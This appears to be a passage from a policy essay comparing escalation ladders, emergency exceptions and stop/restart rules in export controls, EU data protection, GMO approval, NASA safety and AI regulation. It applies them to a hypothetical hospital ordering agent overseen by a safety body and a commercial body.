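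### The American export ladder

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export certain technologies with military uses, including advanced AI chips bound for China. Commerce shares these decisions with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), set out what happens when the departments disagree. The current regulation, *Part 750* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that issues the licences, keeps the same steps.

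| Step | Who decides, and by what rule | Time limit | How a dispute goes higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce decides alone or refers the application | 9 days | By referral to the other departments |
| Referral | Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 days | Automatically, if they disagree |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides alone after hearing the departments | 14 days | Appeal within 5 days by an official whom the Senate has confirmed |
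| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries | 11 days | Appeal within 5 days by the head of a department |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of department heads | 11 days | Appeal within 5 days by the head of a department |
| President | Decides alone | None | No further step |

The limits add up to 90 days, and by then the departments must have settled the application or sent it to the President. A department that doesn't answer within its 30 days, or recommends denial without citing a legal basis, counts as having no objection.

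In practice an application can take much longer. The clock stops while Commerce checks a foreign buyer or waits for another government. It also stops when the applicant agrees to a delay, which companies tend to do if the alternative is a refusal. Clinton's order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company can't use it to sue over a missed deadline.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, describes the chair in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* as a Commerce civil servant with a duty to be neutral. She adds that if the Advisory Committee ties, the chair's earlier decision stands, a rule that appears in neither the order nor the regulation. The Advisory Committee now has four votes, so ties are possible. If the chair has approved a licence, Commerce needs only one ally to uphold it, because Defense, State and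 Energy must all vote together to overturn it. If the chair has refused the licence, Commerce needs two allies to get it approved.

The chair decides some kinds of cases alone, but the Operating Committee votes on those involving commercial communication satellites, some jet engine technology and, under a 2018 law, emerging technologies the government has chosen to control.

Disputes seldom reach the higher levels. Kim says that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions to the Advisory Committee. In fiscal year 2023, when the bureau handled 37,943 applications, those shares would have meant about 380 disputes at the first committee and 20 to 40 at the second. The departments may agree on most cases, but each appeal also needs the signature of a more senior official, who will want to reserve appeals for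 important cases.

In 2021 members of Congress proposed letting any single department's view prevail, because they believed Commerce routinely ignored Defense. Kim denies this and says the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts or regulations didn't support it. She was defending her own decisions, but she rightly objects that the proposal would have given every department an absolute veto.

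### Nvidia's chips

In the most valuable recent cases, the President or his officials announced the answer before the departments had finished their review. In July 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said that the government had assured it of approval to sell its H20 chip in China, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement*. Commerce had issued no licences more than two weeks later. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) quotes an official who called the backlog of export licence applications the longest in more than three decades. The bureau had averaged 38 days per application in fiscal 2023. Commerce replied that it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions.

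The more powerful H200 chip followed a similar course. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in November 2025 that the decision "sits right on the desk of Donald Trump" (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). Trump approved sales in December, in return for a 25% cut for the government. In January 2026 the bureau dropped its effective presumption of denial and began judging applications case by case. Applicants had to show that American customers wouldn't face shortages and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*).

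The lower part of the ladder did operate after that. Commerce sent the H200 applications to the other three departments, and by early February it had finished its own analysis but State was still pressing for tougher conditions, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*. In the meantime, Chinese buyers held back their orders, so State's objection had some effect even without a vote.

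C's side also took part in setting the conditions. Commerce gave Nvidia a draft, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and an Nvidia lawyer presented the Chinese companies' position to the agencies, according to a congressional summary of his testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any edits. Asking buyers whether a condition is workable is sensible, but the conditions were meant to restrain these companies.

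Between December 2025 and May 2026, the bureau approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, while Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, got all 150,000 (figures from Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*). The review cut some requests heavily, but the totals don't show which department wanted the cuts.

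There is some evidence that Commerce overrode the other departments. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two unnamed people said that he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, but Stanciuc had not independently verified the report.

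Approving a licence over objections doesn't necessarily break the rules. The Operating Committee's chair may approve a licence that Defense opposes, and the approval becomes final if Defense doesn't appeal within five days. The process would be bypassed if staff issued the licence without going to the committee, or if the chair took orders from Kessler. The published accounts don't show which of these happened, or whether anyone appealed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubts that Commerce carried out any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia says the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports.

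Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China required both an American licence and Beijing's permission to import them. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it halted shipments.

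Even a decision by the President may not end a dispute. Senior officials wanted export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5, and that the Commerce Department had still not acted by November 11. The department denied part of the account.

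The disputed measure was a listing on the Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Commerce Secretary Reportedly Blocked Crackdown on Suspected Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. A separate committee votes on proposed listings within 30 days, and disputes go up to the same boards and finally to the President. If a vote produces no majority by the deadline, the case moves up a level, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. Commerce did issue a broader rule on November 16 to close loopholes in the chip controls, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. But if the report about Megaspeed is right, Commerce lost the argument three times and still got its way for months because it had to carry out the decision. An escalation process therefore needs a deadline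 for acting on a ruling as well as for making one.

### Europe's data protection authorities

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses a falling majority. A company that operates across the Union deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland. The Irish authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority won't accept an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. Article 65 of the regulation sets the rules for the vote:

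1. The Board has one month to reach a decision by a two-thirds majority of its members.
2. It can take a second month if the case is complex.
3. If it still has no decision, a simple majority is enough during the next two weeks.
4. If the members split evenly, the chair's vote decides.

The national authorities cannot issue their own decisions on the disputed question while the Board considers it. After the Board rules, the lead authority has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the ruling.

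The lower threshold affects bargaining even before it applies. With 27 votes, two-thirds is 18 and a simple majority is 14. A group of 15 can't win in the first two months, but it has little reason to make concessions to the other 12 if it can win alone in the third. The higher threshold therefore encourages compromise mainly when the majority is in a hurry.

The Board adopted nine binding decisions under Article 65 from 2020 to 2023, six of them about Meta's services, and it appears to have adopted few, if any, since. These decisions can lead to much larger fines. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data, and eight other authorities objected to parts of the draft decision. Ireland referred the dispute to the Board on June 3, 2021. The Board ruled on July 28, while the two-thirds rule still applied, and told Ireland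 to reassess the fine, which rose to €225 million. In a 2023 case about sending Facebook users' data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine, but the Board's decision led to one of €1.2 billion.

The authorities that wanted stricter enforcement therefore had real power, even though another body ran the investigation. When the Board also told Ireland to investigate Meta further, Ireland sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. The EU's General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025.

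The vote takes up little of the total time. Ireland's WhatsApp case took 33 months, from the opening of the investigation in December 2018 to the announcement of the fine in September 2021, but the Board had the dispute for only about eight weeks. A 2025 EU regulation on enforcement procedure, which applies from April 2027, therefore concentrates on the earlier stages. It limits most cross-border investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex. The lead authority must also send the others a summary of the key issues early on, so they can disagree before it spends two years on a draft.

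### Genetically modified crops

In the EU, decisions on genetically modified food and crops almost always fall to the European Commission. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a product's risks, and the Commission then proposes to authorise or refuse it. A committee of the member states votes on the proposal by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the states representing 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the result is "no opinion", and the proposal goes to an appeal committee with the same members and voting rule. After a second "no opinion", the Commission may adopt the proposal.

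The second committee rarely changes anything, because the same governments vote again on much the same question. In 2015 and 2016 the Commission adopted 17 authorisations for genetically modified organisms and other sensitive products, such as the weedkiller glyphosate, after the states had failed to take a position. The Commission has acknowledged that deciding without the states' support was meant to be an exception but became the norm for these products. The European Parliament passed 36 resolutions against genetically modified products between 2014 and 2019, but they didn't bind the Commission.

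This suits some governments. A minister who privately wants cheap imported animal feed, but whose voters dislike genetic modification, can abstain and let the Commission approve the product and take the blame. In 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained publicly that it wasn't right for the Commission to have to decide when governments couldn't.

In 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions in the appeal committee, publish each government's vote there, and allow a further appeal meeting of ministers. It also wanted the power to ask the Council, where the governments meet at a higher level, for a non-binding opinion. Ignoring abstentions could have had a large effect. Suppose 13 states with 48% of the population vote in favour, seven with 22% vote against, and seven with 30% abstain. The proposal lacks a qualified majority under the existing rule. If abstentions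 are ignored, it passes with the support of 65% of the states that voted and about 69% of their population.

Publishing the votes would have addressed the blame-shifting more directly. But the governments in the Council never agreed to the reform, so it didn't become law. They had little reason to give up an arrangement that spared them an unpopular vote. In 2023 they twice failed to reach a qualified majority on renewing the approval of glyphosate, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

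A different reform did pass. Since 2015, member states have been able to keep EU-authorised genetically modified crops from being grown on their territory, and more than half have used this right for at least part of it. Letting each country decide works tolerably for crops but wouldn't work for something that crosses borders easily, such as an AI model whose weights are online.

Under the AI Act, the Commission also rules on disputed national restrictions, but a restriction that nobody challenges counts as justified without a vote.

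### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had damaged a wing at launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements as well as its costs and schedule. The programme had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could have destroyed the shuttle or killed the crew. The board recommended that an independent authority take over the requirements and all waivers to them.

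NASA has since separated the two roles. A programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and the overall result. *Technical authorities* for engineering, safety and health are responsible for the requirements in their fields and must approve any departure from them. Their funding comes from outside the programme. When a decision leaves people at risk, those people, such as the astronauts, must also formally consent.

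At NASA, anyone who thinks a decision is wrong can accept it, record a disagreement but support it, or raise a *formal dissent*. A dissent goes up through the managers and the technical authorities at the same time, so a manager who dislikes it can't keep it from the people above. If the managers and technical authorities disagree at every level, the Administrator decides. The rules call for a resolution before the programme acts whenever possible, but the manager can go ahead "at risk" in the meantime after telling the next level up. That is acceptable for ordering a part the programme may have to scrap, but much less so for a launch.

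The evidence that people use the process comes mostly from individual cases. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle flight, because foam might still come off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, so the risk was mainly to the vehicle. The two officials accepted that reasoning and didn't appeal. The flight landed safely, though that doesn't prove the risk was small.

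In 2009 the engineers had more success. A fragment had broken off a fuel valve on an earlier shuttle flight. After a review that lasted most of a day, managers postponed the next launch because too many specialists thought they didn't understand the danger. The shuttle flew about a month late, after more tests. NASA doesn't appear to publish a count of formal dissents or their results, so it's hard to say how typical these cases are.

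### How the four compare

| System | Speed | Who answers for the decision | What those worried about safety can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences | 90 days on paper, often longer | Hard to tell, since licensing records are normally confidential | Delay and conditions; a refusal if they win the vote or the President |
| Article 65 | About two and a half months after referral | The Board and the lead authority, which publish their decisions | A stricter outcome than the lead authority wanted |
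| Genetically modified products | Two votes, then the Commission decides | The Commission, though governments could have decided | Little at EU level without a qualified majority |
| NASA | No fixed number of days | The Administrator, by name | A hearing at the top, but no final veto |

Article 65 gives the stricter side the most power, but its members are all regulators with the same mandate. S and C have different jobs, and a committee with equal numbers from each would probably tie on most important questions and leave the decision to its chair. The export ladder is closer to their situation and has the most precise deadlines of the four, but outsiders can't tell whether officials followed it for the largest chip sales in its history.

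NASA's process is formally weaker because one person can overrule every engineer. But Griffin had to do so openly, with the objections on record, and he would have had to explain himself to the families if the crew had died. Letting one person decide only works if that person can't hide the objections. Under the export rules, a President could overrule the Defense Department without the public learning that it had objected.

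### A ladder for the hospital agent

Suppose the rules have both bodies decide where the agent may run. S wants it kept off children's wards, C wants to sell it to whole hospitals, and one of them declares a dispute. A 60-day escalation ladder might look like this.

| Days | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The project leads | Both must agree |
| 11–20 | The heads of S and C | Both must agree; otherwise each signs a final proposal |
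| 21–45 | A children's doctor, a hospital pharmacist and a software safety engineer | A majority picks one of the two proposals |
| 46–60 | The health minister, if the head of S or C appeals within five days | The minister may choose the other proposal and must publish the reasons |

S and C would agree on a list of possible panel members before any dispute, and three would be drawn from it at random. If the minister didn't answer by day 60, the panel's choice would stand. Until the escalation process ended, the agent would run only on wards that both bodies had approved.

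The panel's method encourages both bodies to propose compromises. C might propose deploying the agent in whole hospitals, with a pharmacist checking every order for a child, and S might propose adult wards plus a trial on one children's ward. Either proposal would be easier to accept than the bodies' original positions. Both proposals could still be bad, so neither the panel nor the minister could choose one that exceeds S's limit on harmful orders. If both exceed it, the agent stays off the disputed wards. S would also keep its right to withdraw the agent at any time, without going through the escalation process.

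The minister is the weakest part of this design. C may expect a minister who has promised cheaper hospitals to take its side, and then have little reason to moderate its proposal. Ending the ladder with the panel would avoid this, but three unelected people would then make the final decision about a risk to children. Requiring the minister to publish the panel's reasons next to his own is a reasonable compromise, because few ministers would want to overrule a children's doctor in public without a good argument.

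The ruling should take effect five days after it becomes final, through software that controls which wards can use the agent. An administrator independent of both bodies should control that software, so that the losing body cannot delay the ruling. The losing body could reopen the question only with new evidence, such as error rates from the trial ward.

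## Urgent cases: provisional approvals, waivers and emergency stops

Any procedure that requires several consents also needs a quick way to act without some of them. A 60-day ladder is too slow for a hospital in the second week of an epidemic. If half its pharmacists are ill, the hospital may want to use the ordering agent on wards where S, the safety body, hasn't yet approved it. If the agent starts ordering ten times the right dose, nobody should have to convene two committees before switching it off.

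The danger is that everyone will use the urgent route. In the earlier example, two careful reviewers together pass 4% of unsound systems, and one alone passes 20%. If urgent applications skip the second reviewer and half of all applications count as urgent, 12% of unsound systems get through. C, the commercial body, will consider many of its applications urgent because losing sales to a rival's launch feels like an emergency.

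This happened with European pesticides. In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, but governments could still permit a pesticide for up to 120 days in an emergency. A permit could cover a whole sowing season, and a government could issue another one the next year. Eleven governments issued emergency permits for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. The European Food Safety Authority examined 17 of them and found all 17 justified. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments couldn't use the emergency power to allow seeds treated with products the EU had expressly banned.

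Rules for urgently starting an AI system need to be tighter than rules for urgently stopping one, because a mistaken start exposes people to a system that nobody has finished checking. After a mistaken stop, people usually go back to whatever they did before.

### Starting before the assessment is finished

The EU AI Act normally requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses the system. Article 46 allows an exception. Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency phone lines, and the rescue service wants an AI system to sort the calls by urgency. The procedure has four steps:

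1. The national market surveillance authority receives a justified request. The reason must be exceptional and concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial assets and infrastructure.
2. The authority may allow the system in its own country for a limited period while the assessment continues. It must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
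3. The authority tells the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the authorisation as justified.
4. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. If it finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

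In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may use the system first and request authorisation during or after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results.

The second step excuses the company from the procedure, but the system must still meet the standard. This is awkward because the authority must conclude that the system complies before anyone has completed the assessment. For most of the systems Article 46 covers, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the exception doesn't save a wait for an outside inspector. The Commission has no deadline for its decision, and the system can presumably stay in use until then.

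Article 46 has had little use so far because the high-risk duties for uses such as emergency calls and policing were postponed until December 2027, and until then companies have no assessment to skip. The hospital agent would need a different exception anyway, because Article 46 doesn't cover medical devices, which have emergency provisions in their own safety laws.

### Police cameras and the 24-hour rule

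The AI Act's other fast path has been in force since February 2, 2025. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use these systems to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use them to act against an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

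Each use normally needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. Under Article 5(3), police in a justified emergency may start without it but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Even in an emergency, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights before starting, but they can register the system in an EU database later.

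The deletion rule is a good idea because it removes much of the benefit of starting without justification, but it can't remove all of it. Officers who have located a suspect will still know where he was, and deleting the file doesn't undo a wrongful arrest.

The 24-hour deadline also applies only to the request. The Act sets none for the judge's decision, so if the judge takes three days, police could scan a railway station for almost four days without authorisation. A national law could fix this by making the permission lapse unless the judge confirms it within, say, 48 hours.

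Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, the facial recognition system doesn't yet have to pass the Act's conformity assessment, though Article 5 still requires a judge to approve its use. Until those duties begin, the judge may have to decide whether a search is necessary without the evidence about error rates that the assessment would have supplied.

### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

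The American military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before *fielding*, or operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign both times. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also signs before fielding.

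The officials must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon stays within set limits on time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The Pentagon's director of operational testing has a representative on the working group that advises the officials but doesn't get a vote.

If one of the three officials withholds approval, the weapon can't proceed. The directive sets no deadline for them and has no tie-breaking rule. All three serve under the Secretary of Defense, who could presumably settle a dispute by giving an order, but the directive doesn't describe an appeal process.

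The directive lets any of the four officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver ends. An official whose colleague has refused to sign can also make the request, so the waiver could serve as the missing tie-breaker whenever someone can call the need urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

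The loophole is limited because the deputy secretary's waiver power doesn't cover the directive's testing requirements or its separate legal review requirement. But if the deputy secretary waives the senior review, none of the three officials has to verify that the testing was adequate.

Many weapons do not need the review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, such as those by missiles and drones. It also exempts *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. As with robotaxis, whether a system needs review depends a lot on who classifies it. The working group advises on classification when a military service asks.

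### What the public knows about approvals and waivers

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department's directive on autonomous weapons had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that those that did had received waivers. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a CSIS analysis from before the 2023 revision, described the lack of any attempt to pass the review as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigor. It could equally show that developers kept an operator in the design to avoid the review, which may be the rule's most useful effect.

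The Pentagon later stopped giving even that much detail. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

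Official descriptions of the policy can also mislead. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". But the directive exists partly to govern weapons that choose targets without an operator, and the Congressional Research Service notes that American policy doesn't prohibit them. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the Pentagon as saying that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same report says that the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, states that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

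Two provisions of the annual defence act give the U.S. Congress more information about approvals and waivers for lethal autonomous weapons. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires a yearly report through 2029 that lists the weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* adds that the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The report and the notifications must be unclassified but may have classified annexes. Neither provision requires publication, and a weapon with a waiver could be used in combat for a month before Congress learns of it.

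The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would protect troops and allies if a rapid update sped up fielding or shortened testing.

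Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would write the review process into law, while the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate's approach protects the veto better, because the department can rewrite its own directive when it wants to avoid a required signature. But the draft relies heavily on the operational testing office, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

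### Any one may stop, all must agree to restart

Under the usual rule for emergency stops, either S or C can act alone to switch off the hospital agent, but both must agree before it restarts.

The first half of the rule makes sense because the bodies notice different things. Suppose each has a 60% chance of spotting a dangerous fault in the first week, independently of the other. If either can stop the agent, the chance of a stop that week is 84%. If both must agree, it is 36%. Letting either body stop the agent also causes more false alarms. If each body wrongly suspects a fault in 5% of years, again independently, the agent is stopped by mistake in nearly 10% of years, compared with about 0.25% if both must agree.

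Let *u* be the chance that the agent has become unsound, *G* the deaths a sound agent prevents in a year, and *L* the deaths an unsound one causes. Leaving aside the disruption of switching over, a stop during the investigation saves lives if

u > G / (G + L).

With the earlier figures of ten deaths prevented and sixty caused, the threshold is a one-in-seven chance of a fault. S can therefore act before it is fairly sure there is a fault, and requiring proof would lead to more deaths.

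Even less evidence can justify a narrower stop. If S suspects only the doses for children, and one of the ten deaths a sound agent prevents is in the children's wards, switching the agent off in those wards alone is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 61. The software should therefore let either body stop the agent in one ward, or stop one of its functions, without stopping the rest.

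The second half of the rule encourages tactical stops. On the ten-step scale, an agent released at 5 was stuck there because no change suited both bodies. But if S stops the agent, the status quo drops to 0, and S can offer to restart it at 3, S's ideal, which C will accept. C can likewise withdraw the agent, blame a fault, and propose a restart at almost 6, the most S would accept. In both cases, patients go without the agent while the bodies bargain.

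The remedy is to limit the restart decision to the suspected fault, which the body that stops the agent should name within a few days. Once tests show that C has fixed the fault, or that it never existed, the agent should return on its previous terms. If S wants a permanently narrower release, it can ask for one separately. An outside reviewer should also be able to lift a stop if the body that ordered it can't produce evidence by a fixed date.

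Requiring everyone's consent can also greatly delay a restart. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, two days before the United States did. The American regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Europe's in January 2021 and China's in December 2021. If every regulator had needed to consent before any country resumed flights, American airlines would have waited about another year. Instead, each regulator controlled only its own airlines and airspace, so a cautious regulator could protect its passengers early without making every other country wait.

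Under American rules for offshore oil rigs, by contrast, anyone on board may stop work that creates an imminent danger, but one designated person decides when it resumes and must record the decision in writing. This is quick, but that person usually works for the company that loses money while work is stopped. For an AI system, the same rule would let C decide when to restart. California's robotaxi regulators are still arguing over a similar question, which is how a company recovers its second permit after a suspension.

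### When stopping is the danger

All this assumes that the hospital can go back to its old methods. After two years with the agent, it may have fewer pharmacists, and its junior doctors may never have worked without the agent.

In 2021 the medical device maker Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and release particles. It told people who used the machines for sleep apnoea to stop using them, but told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop without consulting their doctors. The fault was much the same, but losing ventilation could kill the second group sooner than the foam could.

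The calculation for the hospital agent changes in the same way. Suppose switching it off without warning causes two deaths in the confusion, and the investigation takes a month. Stopping it then saves lives only if the chance of a fault is above about 49%, compared with 14% before. If the hospital instead takes three days to hand the work over and the disruption causes an average of 0.2 deaths, the threshold falls to about 18%, even after counting the harm a faulty agent could do in those three days.

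It may therefore sometimes be safer to switch the agent to a mode in which it suggests doses and a person enters every order than to shut it off completely. The hospital should rehearse working without the agent a few times a year, and S should treat a failed rehearsal as a reason to limit how widely the agent is deployed. Otherwise, C can sell so many copies that a stop becomes too disruptive to consider, and S will be unable to use its veto in practice.

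By contrast, the US memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Liang reports that a few months earlier the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

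The memorandum takes away the developer's power to act alone. A supplier that could switch off a missile defence system during an attack would be dangerous, but the developer is often the first to learn of a fault. A sensible compromise would require the developer to report a suspected fault at once and a named commander to answer within hours. The directive already requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a system's functions, so they should be able to act on the warning.

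### Keeping the exceptions narrow

| Safeguard | Article 46 | Article 5(3) | Directive 3000.09 waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A limited period, with no stated maximum | Only as long as strictly necessary | None required; Congress learns the expected duration |
| Later review | Other countries and the Commission have 15 days to object | A judge or independent authority, asked within 24 hours | None required |
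| Written reasons | A justified request | A reasoned request | A rationale sent to Congress within 30 days |
| Who answers for it | The national authority | The police, then whoever authorises the use | The deputy secretary of defense |
| Publication | None required by the article | Yearly totals from the Commission | None required |

Later review by someone who didn't make the decision is probably the most valuable of these safeguards, particularly when losing the review has consequences, as it does under Article 5(3). An expiry date works well to stop an exception from continuing because people forgot about it, but it does little to prevent repeated exceptions, as the pesticide permits showed. It therefore needs to be paired with a rule that a second exception for the same system must go through the ordinary procedure.

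Requiring written reasons for a decision discourages officials from making it. The defence act requires officials to explain waivers, which makes waiving slightly harder. A Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026 on counter-drone systems makes refusing harder instead. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. ExecutiveGov describes no matching duty to explain an approval, so an official with many requests to decide has an incentive to approve them. The memo's other rules are more balanced. Interim approvals can be conditional or time-limited, every hurdle gets an owner and a deadline, and a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the Secretary's office rather than being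 approved automatically.

Naming a responsible official helps only if that person can't delegate the decision. A separate rule in NSPM-11 is a good example. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against NSPM-11's policies, but allows exceptions of up to one year. The head of the agency must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, "without designee". Agency heads will probably grant fewer exceptions if they have to sign personally.

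Publication is the hardest safeguard to get in policing and defence, where secrecy is sometimes necessary. But a yearly count of waivers would reveal little to an enemy and would show whether waivers were becoming routine. A hospital doesn't have the same need for secrecy, so if S lets the agent onto a new ward during an epidemic, it can post the reason, the approving official's name and the end date on the ward's door. The permission could last 30 days, and any extension would need the consent of both S and C.
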